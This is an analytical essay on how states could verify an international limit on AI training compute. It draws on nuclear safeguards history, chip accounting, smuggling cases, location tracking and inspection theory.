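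Researchers worry most about data centers hidden underground or underwater. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could technically train a model on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s under the sea, but only under demanding conditions, mainly because large training runs need frequent repairs by hand. Satellites would have a good chance of detecting the construction but a much lower chance of finding the finished site, because its heat would show only in very shallow or calm water. Repairs would be far easier in an old mine, and a state could pass off the construction as mining, though the site might be easier to find once it was running than one underwater. A verifier therefore has to watch during construction, which means keeping an archive of images taken before anyone was suspicious.

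Koopmanschap and Barten also offer a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. They count 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to an owner. They expect that researchers could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. That limit is not very reassuring, because a million chips would make a cluster comparable to the largest known. It may also be wrong, since a verifier can know who owns a chip without knowing which building it is in.

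### Electricity, purchases and money

A site that is invisible from above still needs electricity. Data centers use a lot of power at a nearly constant rate, day and night, unlike offices or shops, so a list of large, steady electricity customers would be a good place to start. A 2023 estimate, which Koopmanschap and Barten cite, put the number of data centers worldwide at 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts and 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts. Inspectors or analysts could check the second group one by one.

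Cryptocurrency mines and many industrial plants have the same round-the-clock demand for power as data centers. The US government has identified 137 American cryptocurrency mines, the largest drawing up to 500 megawatts. The bigger difficulty is that the rival's own utilities hold the customer records, so a verifier would have to steal them or put sensors near the power lines. National statistics are too coarse to reveal a single site. China generates about 1,200 gigawatts on average, by the figures in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, and a 100-megawatt site would use one part in 12,000 of that. A data center built at a power plant might not appear in the grid's records at all.

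Wasil and colleagues propose using trade records, which can show where chips went, to look for a country that imports many more AI chips than its declared data centers could use. This comparison misses chips that the rival makes itself or smuggles in. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents smuggled into China through 2025. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that data centers also need many other specialised parts, and that the suppliers' records could expose a site whose chips don't appear in any records.

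Procurement documents can reveal purchases too small for satellites to detect. C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, examined Chinese contracts from July 2025 to January 2026. Its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted American chips in that time, for about $1.7 million, often within large orders for many other products. However, 56 chips are too few to train a leading model.

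The Chinese military also publishes tenders. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of them from three years and finds that the military is buying advanced American chips and models trained on American chips. Tenders are good evidence of what the military wants but poor evidence of how much it has. A secret program would presumably not publish them.

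Large projects also leave financial traces. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) considers a state or company that secretly trains a model on many small clusters, each below the size that must be registered under MIRI's draft. Matching Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, would cost about $441 million. Auditors could look for a buyer splitting its purchases to stay below the limit, as banks look for customers who split cash deposits to avoid a report.

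This would work better against a company than against a government. The sum is less than 0.2 percent of China's published defence budget, and a state-owned bank paying a state contractor would have no reason to alert Washington. Foreign banks would see only what the project bought abroad.

### People, papers and intercepted messages

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He inferred that they were working on a bomb and wrote to tell Stalin. That inference would be hard to make about AI today because the leading companies already keep their methods secret for commercial reasons. OpenAI described the design and training of GPT-3 in detail in 2020, and Google published research in 2022 on how performance grows with compute and data. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* calls for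 a return to that openness. If companies did return to it, a halt in publication would again be evidence of secret work.

Hiring may now be the better signal. Job advertisements, conference lists and professional profiles show where known researchers work, even without the interviews that MIRI proposes. But companies recruit aggressively from one another, so most moves will be innocent, and a team that never changes employer would leave no such trace.

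Human sources can reveal a project of any size. A single engineer can expose one that fits in a container and explain what it is for, which no photograph can do. Large projects have more potential sources. Epoch AI notes that about 3,000 people from several organisations were working on the Abilene site in July 2025. Wasil and colleagues suggest paying informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The Commission paid $83 million in total to three people who exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money. Unlike them, a Chinese engineer who became an informant would risk a trial for espionage.

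Informants also lie. An Iraqi defector known as Curveball invented the mobile germ laboratories that the United States cited before invading Iraq in 2003. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make human sources more important, because technical collection will become cheap and disinformation will flood the other channels. The argument is reasonable, although the CIA has an interest in making it, because fake documents and messages are getting easier to produce and it is harder to fake a source whom an officer has met and tested over several years.

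Interception contributed greatly to nuclear arms control. Missiles under test radioed measurements to the ground, and the other side recorded them. In the SALT II treaty of 1979, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to encrypt these signals where doing so would impede verification. An AI training run broadcasts no such signals, because the chips exchange data through cables inside the building. An interceptor would have to rely on staff messages or break into the laboratory's network. If a developer split the run across several sites, data would pass between them, but it would probably be encrypted and look much like other traffic. Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate the smallest project that interception could reveal. One careless message could be enough to expose a very small project, but even a large one might go undetected if its staff were disciplined.

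### What released models reveal

A state can also test its rival's models. This gives the most direct evidence of what a program has achieved, and Chinese companies make it easy by releasing the weights of many of their best models. Testing can reveal a small project as well as a large one, but only if the project releases a model.

Testing a rival's public models gives only a minimum estimate of what it can do, and gives it late, because a laboratory may have had a stronger model for months and kept it for its own use. Andrew Lohn (2026) gave an American example in April, in testimony to a congressional commission on China. He said China would have to steal Anthropic's Mythos model to learn what it could do, because Anthropic had not opened it to public testing. Tests can also overstate a rival's own ability, since a model distilled from an American one may do well on them even if its developer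 could not have reached that level alone.

Tests also do not reliably show how much compute went into a model. The low cost of R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, surprised investors and senior American officials.

### Arnold's objection and the reply

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold takes R1 as a warning in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). He was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that states should deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening sabotage. Such deterrence requires each state to know how far the other has got, and Arnold argues that they would not know.

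Arnold's main reason is that chips, compute and data centers are poor measures of progress, since a better algorithm or more efficient use of data may matter as much and leaves little to observe. Progress may also come too suddenly for an intelligence service to report it in time. The work is spread over many laboratories, and he thinks Chinese ones are harder to infiltrate than American ones. Spying on a laboratory to monitor it also looks the same as spying to steal its secrets, so monitoring could increase tension.

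Arnold worries that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence, or might miss a new model design. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) also raises doubts about measuring capability from abroad, and recommends limits on chip factories and large concentrations of compute instead.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that leading AI projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers too large and hot to put underground easily. Epoch AI likewise considers the usual comparison with the Manhattan Project misleading, because a modern AI project of that scale would be much harder to keep secret. Hendrycks and Khoja add, correctly, that poor visibility would be dangerous in any race to superintelligence, whether or not anyone threatened sabotage, but this doesn't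 make a rival's project easier to see.

The reply is convincing about sites of 100 megawatts or more, and Arnold is convincing about the research inside them. But R1 is weaker evidence for his case than it looks, because DeepSeek was not hiding its work. Its December 2024 technical report on V3, the model from which it built R1, gave the number of chips and the cost of the final training run. Officials could have read that report, and their surprise came more from inattention than from any limit on what they could observe. A similar advance by a state that kept it secret would be much harder to detect.

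Even a site that everyone can see may reveal little about the work inside. Epoch AI often cannot tell which company is using a data center it has measured, because AI developers rent computing power under secret contracts. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites can distinguish AI data centers from other kinds. Heat output relative to building size is a clue, since a rack of AI chips can draw over 100 kilowatts and an ordinary rack about 10. But a photograph cannot show whether the chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions, because both jobs use the same buildings and cooling. An analyst who finds a 300-megawatt data center therefore learns only where a large training run could take place and roughly how large it could be, whereas one who found an R-7 launch site in 1961 knew what it was for.

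## Counting chips and searching for what was not declared

A verifier who cannot tell from above what a data center is doing can track the chips instead. Scher and Thiergart recommend this over searching for secret buildings. Few companies make AI chips, so a verifier has few places to watch, and the total stays the same if a developer later spreads the chips over many small sites. The verifier works out how many chips a state should have, counts the ones the state can show, and asks what happened to the rest. The IAEA has accounted for plutonium and uranium in this way for half a century.

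### How the IAEA balances its books

For each part of a nuclear plant, the operator draws up a balance, usually once a year, and inspectors check it:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Receipts include anything the plant produces, and shipments include waste. Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, takes in 8,000 kg and sends out 7,900 kg. The books then show 300 kg. If inspectors measure only 292 kg, 8 kg is missing.

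The IAEA calls eight kilograms of plutonium a significant quantity, roughly the amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. How worrying a gap in the accounts is depends on the form of the material. Inspectors can count sealed fuel rods, and if one is missing, somebody has made a mistake or taken it. A reprocessing plant dissolves spent fuel in acid to recover the plutonium, which it handles as liquid and powder. Its operators have to estimate the amount from volumes and samples, and some of it sticks to the equipment. The IAEA expects the balance at such a plant to be uncertain by about 1 percent.

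At a large plant, a 1 percent error is a lot of plutonium. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. That fuel would contain about 8 tonnes of plutonium, so the error would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Japan has repeatedly postponed the plant's completion, according to nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026).

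An inspector who wants to avoid false accusations needs a bigger gap still before raising the alarm. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, gives the formula that the IAEA once used:

smallest detectable loss = 3.29 × relative error × throughput

The 3.29 is twice 1.645. If inspectors set the alarm 1.645 standard errors above zero, it goes off only 5 percent of the time when nothing is missing. A real loss has to be another 1.645 standard errors above the alarm level to set it off 95 percent of the time. At Rokkasho, the smallest loss that meets this standard is 246 kg, enough for 30 bombs. The accounts alone would not reliably reveal a smaller loss, though a thief would also have to defeat the IAEA's cameras and seals.

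Real plants have had gaps of about this size. In 1994, the operator of a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, could not account for about 69 kg of plutonium. Much of it was apparently stuck inside the equipment, and the operator spent $100 million cleaning and replacing that equipment before the gap fell below 10 kg. In the meantime, the IAEA could not rule out that someone had taken enough for a bomb. At Sellafield in England, a broken pipe leaked 190 kg of plutonium in solution, and nobody noticed for eight months. The plant's accountants found the first sign of the leak, while several safety instruments were out of order.

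### The same balance for AI chips

A balance for a state's AI chips has the same entries. The numbers here are invented:

| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 1,500,000 |
| Plus imports | 300,000 |
| Plus domestic production | 400,000 |
| Minus exports | 50,000 |
| Minus chips that inspectors saw destroyed | 150,000 |
| Expected stock | 2,000,000 |
| Inspectors' count | 1,960,000 |
| Unaccounted for | 40,000 |

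If the missing 40,000 chips are H100s, they could break a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP, which 29,000 H100s would reach in 100 days. But if the expected stock is uncertain by 5 percent, or 100,000 chips, the gap may only reflect bad records, and a cheat could hide enough chips for three forbidden runs within that margin. By the IAEA's old formula, the smallest detectable loss would be 329,000 chips. To detect a loss of 29,000, the verifier would have to know the expected stock to within about 0.44 percent.

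Chips are much easier to account for than plutonium because they come in whole units with serial numbers. Inspectors can count them exactly, and can detect missing chips by checking only a random sample. Suppose a state registers 2 million chips, of which 29,000 are missing. If inspectors picked 205 serial numbers at random and asked to see those chips, they would have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one that was missing. If only 290 were missing, which is enough to break MIRI's much lower ceiling, they would have to pick about 20,700 for the same chance, which is tedious but possible.

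Serial numbers also help against two concealment methods on the IAEA's list: borrowing material from another site for an inspection and substituting dummies for real material. A borrowed chip has the wrong number, but a dummy may have the right one on its label, so inspectors would want to see the chip switched on and its identity checked electronically.

All these checks test whether a declaration is correct, and they are cheap. Testing whether it is complete depends on an estimate of how many chips there should be, and the 5 percent comes from that estimate. Most of the error for chips comes from uncertainty about old sales, resales, thefts and factory output from years when nobody kept a register, whereas for plutonium most of it comes from measuring the current stock.

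The error also affects the two rivals differently. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that publishes on AI risk, estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. An error of 5 percent in the American count would then equal about 80 percent of China's total computing power. Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask for a more exact count than American negotiators would need.

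### Iraq before 1991

Iraq showed that a state can pass inspections while building a nuclear bomb. It had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors visited its research center at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year. They confirmed that the reactor fuel Iraq had declared was there. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on ways to enrich uranium in other buildings on the same site and at undeclared plants such as Tarmiya. One method was electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used in the Manhattan Project and then abandoned as inefficient.

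The inspectors were checking whether Iraq's declarations were correct. Their routine access was limited to places where Iraq had declared nuclear material, and they didn't usually ask about nearby buildings. Foreign intelligence services did little better. American aircraft bombed Tarmiya during the Gulf War, apparently without anyone knowing what it was for.

After the war, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq. In June 1991, at a base near Fallujah, a team photographed trucks driving off with the separation equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the enrichment program the next month.

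Iraq also tried to divert fuel it had declared. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it started a crash effort to extract the fuel's highly enriched uranium and make a single bomb before the inspectors could react, but the war stopped the work. The IAEA bases the frequency of its checks on how long a state would need to turn diverted material into bomb parts, which it estimates at one to three months for irradiated fuel and 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal. For chips, the equivalent is the length of a training run. A state that diverted 100,000 H100s could pass 10^26 FLOP in 29 days, so a yearly count would come far too late, and even the 90-day updates to MIRI's register could miss the run.

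### North Korea in 1992

In North Korea, inspectors uncovered a lie at a site the state had declared. In May 1992 the government told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces at the Yongbyon reprocessing plant with cloths and sent the dust to laboratories, which could tell when the plutonium had been separated.

The dating works because one form of plutonium, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of 14.35 years. Reprocessing strips out the americium, so the clock restarts at zero. After t years,

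americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241 = 2^(t ÷ 14.35) − 1

which is about 5 percent after one year, 10 percent after two and nearly 16 percent after three. If North Korea had told the truth, all the samples would have had the same age. They pointed to at least three operations, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium in the waste also failed to match the plutonium that North Korea had shown the inspectors.

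The samples proved that the declaration was false, but they could not show how much plutonium was missing. The IAEA thought that two undeclared sites, visible in American satellite pictures, held waste that would reveal the amount. It demanded access to them in February 1993. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The inspectors caught North Korea because its declaration did not match the dust, which could be dated. AI chips leave no such dust, and the nearest equivalent in a data center is its logs, which the owner can edit. A verifier of AI chips could still look for mismatches, but would need records from several independent parties, so that a false entry in one would conflict with the others.

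### The Additional Protocol

In 1993 the IAEA began Programme 93+2, a revision of its safeguards system meant to check that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. The agency could make some of the changes under its existing powers. Others needed each state's consent, and in 1997 these became the Model Additional Protocol, which a state signs in addition to its ordinary safeguards agreement. More than 140 states now have an additional protocol in force.

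A state with an Additional Protocol has to declare much more than its nuclear material, including uranium mines, research on the fuel cycle and factories that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can ask to visit such places, often with 24 hours' notice, and can take samples there. The IAEA then reviews all its information about the country together, including satellite pictures and trade data. It maps every plausible route by which the state could get material for a bomb and checks for signs of each.

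If the IAEA finds nothing suspicious, it draws the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the state remains in peaceful activities. This conclusion rests on inspectors having found no sign of diversion or undeclared work, which does not prove that there was none. Lyman reports that the IAEA's director of safeguards conceded that even the powers inspectors have under the Additional Protocol could not guarantee the discovery of every undeclared activity. The protocol is also voluntary, so the states that most worry inspectors can decline it or stop applying it. Iran stopped applying it in 2006 and again in 2021.

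An AI pledge could copy the wider declarations by covering plants that make memory for AI chips or assemble the chips into servers, which are the counterparts of centrifuge factories. A verifier could also copy the mapping of routes by listing the ways a state could get a large cluster outside the register. The state could keep back chips it bought before the pledge, smuggle in new ones, make its own or rent them abroad.

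### Few factories, many owners

A verifier could monitor the supply of new chips fairly easily. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the leading AI chips designed outside China. TSMC depends on machines from ASML in the Netherlands, the only company that builds the most advanced kind. Three manufacturers make most of the special fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at a handful of plants could record every new chip before it left.

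Chips can quickly become hard to trace once Nvidia has sold them. The company sells much of its output to other companies that build servers, and the servers may pass through distributors before they reach a data center. In November 2026, for example, Bloomberg's reporters found the serial number of a rack in Shanghai, a GB300 NVL72 with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, in documents that a Chinese firm had filed to get a loan. Selling that model to China without an American licence is illegal.

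According to *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a story carried by The Straits Times, the reporters typed the rack's serial number into a public warranty database and learned that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company, had built it. When they asked Gigabyte who had bought the rack and when, it declined to answer, citing company policy. The serial number therefore identified the manufacturer but not the buyer, whose name is presumably in Gigabyte's sales records.

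A treaty could require companies to open such records. The IAEA already compares what a sender says it shipped with what the receiver measures, and the differences can be large. At the Tokai reprocessing plant, the cumulative difference reached 206 kg of plutonium before Japan revised it to 59 kg. Serial numbers would make the comparison more precise, because a verifier could see which chip went missing between one owner and the next.

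It would still work much better for future sales than for past ones, because some of the earlier buyers were shell companies that no longer exist. If the world's stock of chips keeps growing, the unrecorded ones will become a smaller share of it, but they will still matter until they break. A forbidden run needs a certain number of chips, whatever their share of the world's stock, and better algorithms reduce that number every year.

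### Smuggled chips

Estimates of smuggling differ so much that a verifier who relied on just one could miscount a country's chips by hundreds of thousands. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* cites an estimate that about 140,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Those chips would have made up 10 percent of the country's capacity for training AI, but the higher estimates it cites would raise that share to 40 percent. Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 H100 equivalents through 2025 is hard to compare with the 140,000 because it covers a longer period and uses a different unit.

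The known smuggling cases are large enough to matter individually. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that Senator Mike Rounds's office counted at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with deals of more than $100 million each. At MIRI's price of $500,000 for 16 H100s, $100 million buys 3,200 chips, and eight such deals would buy almost enough for the 10^26 run. Smugglers charge more than list price, so the deals may have bought fewer chips. In one case, 80,000 Hours reports, smugglers had replaced the Nvidia labels with those of an invented brand.

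The Shanghai rack suggests that Nvidia's big server racks can be smuggled, although its chief executive, Jensen Huang, once said they were too large. If each chip in a GB300 rack does the work of about two and a half H100s, 160 racks would be enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. A rack can weigh more than 1,500 kg, so by weight 160 of them would be two or three loads for a Boeing 747 freighter.

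Customs records sometimes expose a mislabeled shipment. In May 2025 a firm linked to the same data center received $11 million of goods by air from Malaysia. The paperwork listed them as storage chassis at $264,108 each, far too much for a storage chassis but about right for a server with Nvidia's Hopper chips. The total implies about 42 units. If they were servers with the usual eight chips each, the shipment held more than the 290 H100s needed to exceed MIRI's ceiling.

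Enforcement can work. After the US threatened to restrict chip sales to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent, according to 80,000 Hours. Some of that fall may be due to smugglers switching to another route. The US Senate has also passed a bill that would pay informants 10 to 30 percent of the fines resulting from their reports.

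An export ban also makes chips harder for a verifier to count, because smugglers leave as few records as they can, while a legal sale leaves an invoice, an address and a serial number. The United States bans sales to keep China's stock of chips small. If the two countries agreed on a pledge, the United States might prefer China to have somewhat more chips with better records.

### Gaming cards and rented servers

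The balance also depends on what counts as an AI chip. 80,000 Hours reports that in 2026 Chinese firms bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, made for gaming and design, to use for AI. These cards fall just under the limits in the export rules. If each did only a tenth of an H100's work, a million of them would equal 100,000 H100s. Slow links between the cards would make them awkward to use for one large training run, but a register that left them out would miss a good deal of computing power. Including them would mean also registering many cards that people use for gaming at home.

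Servers that Chinese companies rent abroad are even harder to account for. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives. Their company had rented about 300 servers there, and they planned to train a model on them and fly home with it. The register would reveal this only if it recorded who uses each cluster as well as who owns it, and if Malaysia took part.

### China's own chips

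American companies have no records of the chips that China makes itself. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion column by a former congressman, says that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. The column gives no source. At that rate, a 5 percent error in the count would be about 57,000 chips a year, though each is weaker than Nvidia's best.

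Counting chips as they leave the factory would help, but a state could hide working chips by reporting them as scrap. A silicon wafer has room for about 60 chips the size of an H100, and some of them come out faulty. A plant that processes 10,000 wafers therefore makes about 600,000 chips. If 60 percent of them work and the state reports 55 percent, it has 30,000 working chips recorded as waste. The IAEA faces the same problem at nuclear plants, where an operator can overstate how much material it has thrown away. Inspectors would have to watch the chips being tested and the rejects being destroyed.

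As an independent check on other counts, a verifier who knew how much memory China had could work out the largest number of AI chips it could have finished. According to 80,000 Hours, only about 16 percent of Huawei's AI chips in 2026 used Chinese-made memory, and the rest depended on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes. This check will become less useful as Chinese memory production grows, and nobody outside China knows the size of the stockpiles.

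Serial numbers can also reveal a rival's output without its help. In the Second World War, Allied statisticians estimated German tank production from the numbers on captured tanks. For August 1942 they arrived at 327 tanks, when conventional intelligence had suggested 1,550. German records later showed 342. The usual formula is

estimated total = highest serial number × (1 + 1 ÷ sample size) − 1

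If analysts obtained 19 Huawei chips and the highest serial number was 570,000, they would estimate a total of about 600,000, with a standard error of around 5 percent. The method assumes that the serial numbers are sequential and the sample is random. Huawei could scramble its numbers at any time, so it would help if negotiators made sequential numbering part of the pledge.

### Checking a chip's location remotely

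Inspectors could visit less often if they could check chips' locations remotely. The usual proposal relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within a one-millisecond round trip is at most 100 km away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip look farther away, but cannot make it look closer.

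The reply has to come from the right chip, so each chip would sign its replies with a secret key. Scher and Thiergart consider the key the main weakness, because a state that extracted it could have another machine reply in the chip's place. They expect new chips would need better protection against tampering, and a state has far more resources for such an attack than a smuggler.

Accuracy is also limited to about 20 miles at best, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not always Singapore from the Malaysian data centers just across the strait, and certainly not a registered building from an unregistered one down the road. Host governments may welcome this imprecision because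 it reveals less about sensitive sites.

The United States is close to requiring something of this kind. The Chip Security Act began as a response to smuggling. A House committee approved a version in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on December 3 the last senator whose approval the bill needed agreed to put it into the annual defense bill. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so the measure will probably become law, but it had not yet done so as of December 4.

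The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) listed timed replies from the chips to a trusted server as one option, along with periodic on-site audits and certificates from American companies that control the chips. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* adds that chipmakers would have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users.

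In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the version the House committee approved calls for "periodic" audits but does not require them to be random or at short notice. An owner who knows the date can have the right chips in place. Rehman says she has no legal training, but the objection is sound, and the IAEA faces the same problem with borrowed material. The committee's version also gave the department up to a year to impose the requirement.

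Nvidia's industry association called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but the company seems to have been more confident in private. Its representatives put nothing in writing, but Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the act, recalled them answering "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

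*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia said on November 30 it will require neoclouds (firms that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software to verify the location and identity of their chips, but gave no start date. The software already monitors more than 100,000 chips, equivalent to about 0.5% of the 20.2 million leading AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten counted worldwide.

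Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argued that tracking chips at scale was not feasible, that owners could fake or disable the signals, and that a location means little without context. A chip in Singapore may be serving local customers or a Chinese laboratory. Nvidia's announcement weakens the first objection, at least for customers who cooperate, but the other two stand. Location checks are more likely to catch a careless reseller than a government, and a chip that stops responding might be broken, unplugged or in a secret data center.

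The rules would also cover only American chips abroad, which China already distrusts. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The Townhall column warns that burdensome rules will push foreign buyers towards Chinese suppliers, as strict controls on American satellites once encouraged foreign firms to build satellites without American parts. The columnist opposes the bill and so has reason to stress this risk, but it should worry a verifier too, because American servers could not locate the chips of buyers who switched. A pledge between the two countries would need a tracking system, which nobody has yet built, that covers Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's and that both sides have examined and neither can secretly control.

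## Letting inspectors in without giving secrets away

A chip register is reliable only if inspectors can check it, and a government may refuse inspections even when it is keeping its word. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing United Nations inspectors, and American officials concluded that it still had weapons to hide. Saddam Hussein was more concerned with preventing a coup. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. His palaces were large enough to conceal a weapons laboratory, but he also lived in them, and the office that had hidden the weapons programs also ran his personal security. Inspectors could hardly have checked the palaces or that office without learning how to attack him.

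In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think that the same difficulty has prevented most arms control. Arms races are wasteful, so rivals should usually prefer a deal. Coe and Vaynman think rivals seldom make one because an inspector checking compliance also learns things that would help in a war or an arms race against the host. Fear of cheating doesn't explain it, because an honest state could otherwise prove its honesty by letting inspectors in.

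### The logic of the model

In their model, one state may arm in secret while the other watches. In each period, say a month, the first state can pay for a secret effort that may or may not succeed. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, it will keep its pledge only if

(p + d × (1 − p)) × r ≥ p × g − c

where p is the chance that a month's effort succeeds, d is the chance that monitoring catches an effort that fails, r is the reward for staying in the deal, g is the gain from success and c is the cost of trying. The left side is what a cheat expects to lose. Success ends the reward because the new weapons soon become obvious, and failure ends it if the monitors notice.

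In an invented example, an attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, the gain is 100, the cost is 2 and the reward is 20. Monitoring then has to catch at least 33 percent of failed attempts. If the gain is 200, it has to catch at least 89 percent. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

The security requirement also sets a maximum level of inspection. Suppose that inspections that catch more than 60 percent of attempts would reveal so much that the watching state would do better to attack or join the race. With a gain of 100, the two states can agree on inspections that catch anywhere from 33 to 60 percent of attempts. With a gain of 200, the minimum is above 60 percent, so no deal is possible.

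If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, there would be no upper limit on them, and Coe and Vaynman show that a deal would then always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. Limiting what else inspectors learn is therefore as valuable to a verifier as improving their ability to detect cheating.

Two of the model's assumptions are too favorable to an AI pledge. The first is that success becomes obvious. A laboratory can keep a powerful AI system for its own use, so its success might stay hidden, and monitoring would have to catch more attempts. The model also leaves out false alarms, which Coe and Vaynman say would make deals harder to sustain. A chip count with a 5 percent error would produce many false alarms.

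The historical evidence for the argument is good, though Coe and Vaynman chose the cases. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could count them. They failed to limit aircraft and armies, where limits would have required inspections. Britain refused inspections partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low and it didn't want France to discover what the navy minister called "the bareness of the cupboard". The arms races that Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, though this one problem may not have caused all of that spending.

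An inspector at an AI data center might see how the operator connects its chips, which is a valuable trade secret, or how often the chips break down, which a struggling program would want to hide. The layout of the cooling plant and power lines would interest a rival that had adopted the proposed strategy of deterring AI projects by threatening sabotage.

### Where AI falls on two scales

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) use two variables to explain why some technologies are easier to inspect than others. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. The more widely it is used, the more unrelated secrets an inspector is likely to come across. They classified 24 weapons technologies on both variables and compared the result with the record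 of negotiations.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles from about 1970: treaties faced few obstacles | Warships, tanks: treaties with limited inspections or none |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: treaties with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites from about 1970: almost no treaties |

Researchers use the term "dead zone" for technologies that inspectors can't check without going inside a facility, where they would also learn too many other military secrets. Nuclear technology is outside the dead zone because it is so separate from other military technology. Inspectors do have to go inside, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, but they learn little there about the host's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial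 secrets from their nuclear plants, but they raised no wider military objection. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that they had no bomb.

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone and expect attempts to control it to face "insurmountable challenges". Military and civilian systems differ mainly in their code, which neither side would show, and AI is spreading into almost everything else a state might want to protect.

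That verdict is convincing for a ban on military AI but less so for a ceiling on training compute. A ceiling would apply to every large run, so the verifier wouldn't need to know whether a model was for military or civilian use, but would still have to tell a large training run from other work on the same chips. Coe and Vaynman consider a similar idea for the 1930s, a ban on making any motor vehicles, civilian or military, and note that it would have been easy to check but very expensive. Vaynman and Volpe's 24 cases leave out technologies that are only components of weapons, such as microprocessors, so their data include no direct precedent for a limit on chips.

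A ceiling does not solve the problem of integration, however. One cluster may serve a laboratory, a bank and an intelligence agency, so an inspector checking the laboratory's work may also learn about the other two.

Military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier to tell apart over time. In 1964, American negotiators could not distinguish Soviet space rockets from missiles, because both used the same boosters and launch sites, and talks on a missile freeze failed. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known pads. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and agreement followed. Governments could try to create a similar separation in AI by confining large training runs to dedicated sites with no military work or customer data, so that inspectors would find fewer unrelated secrets. Developers would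 dislike the expense, because the chips could not earn money from customers between runs.
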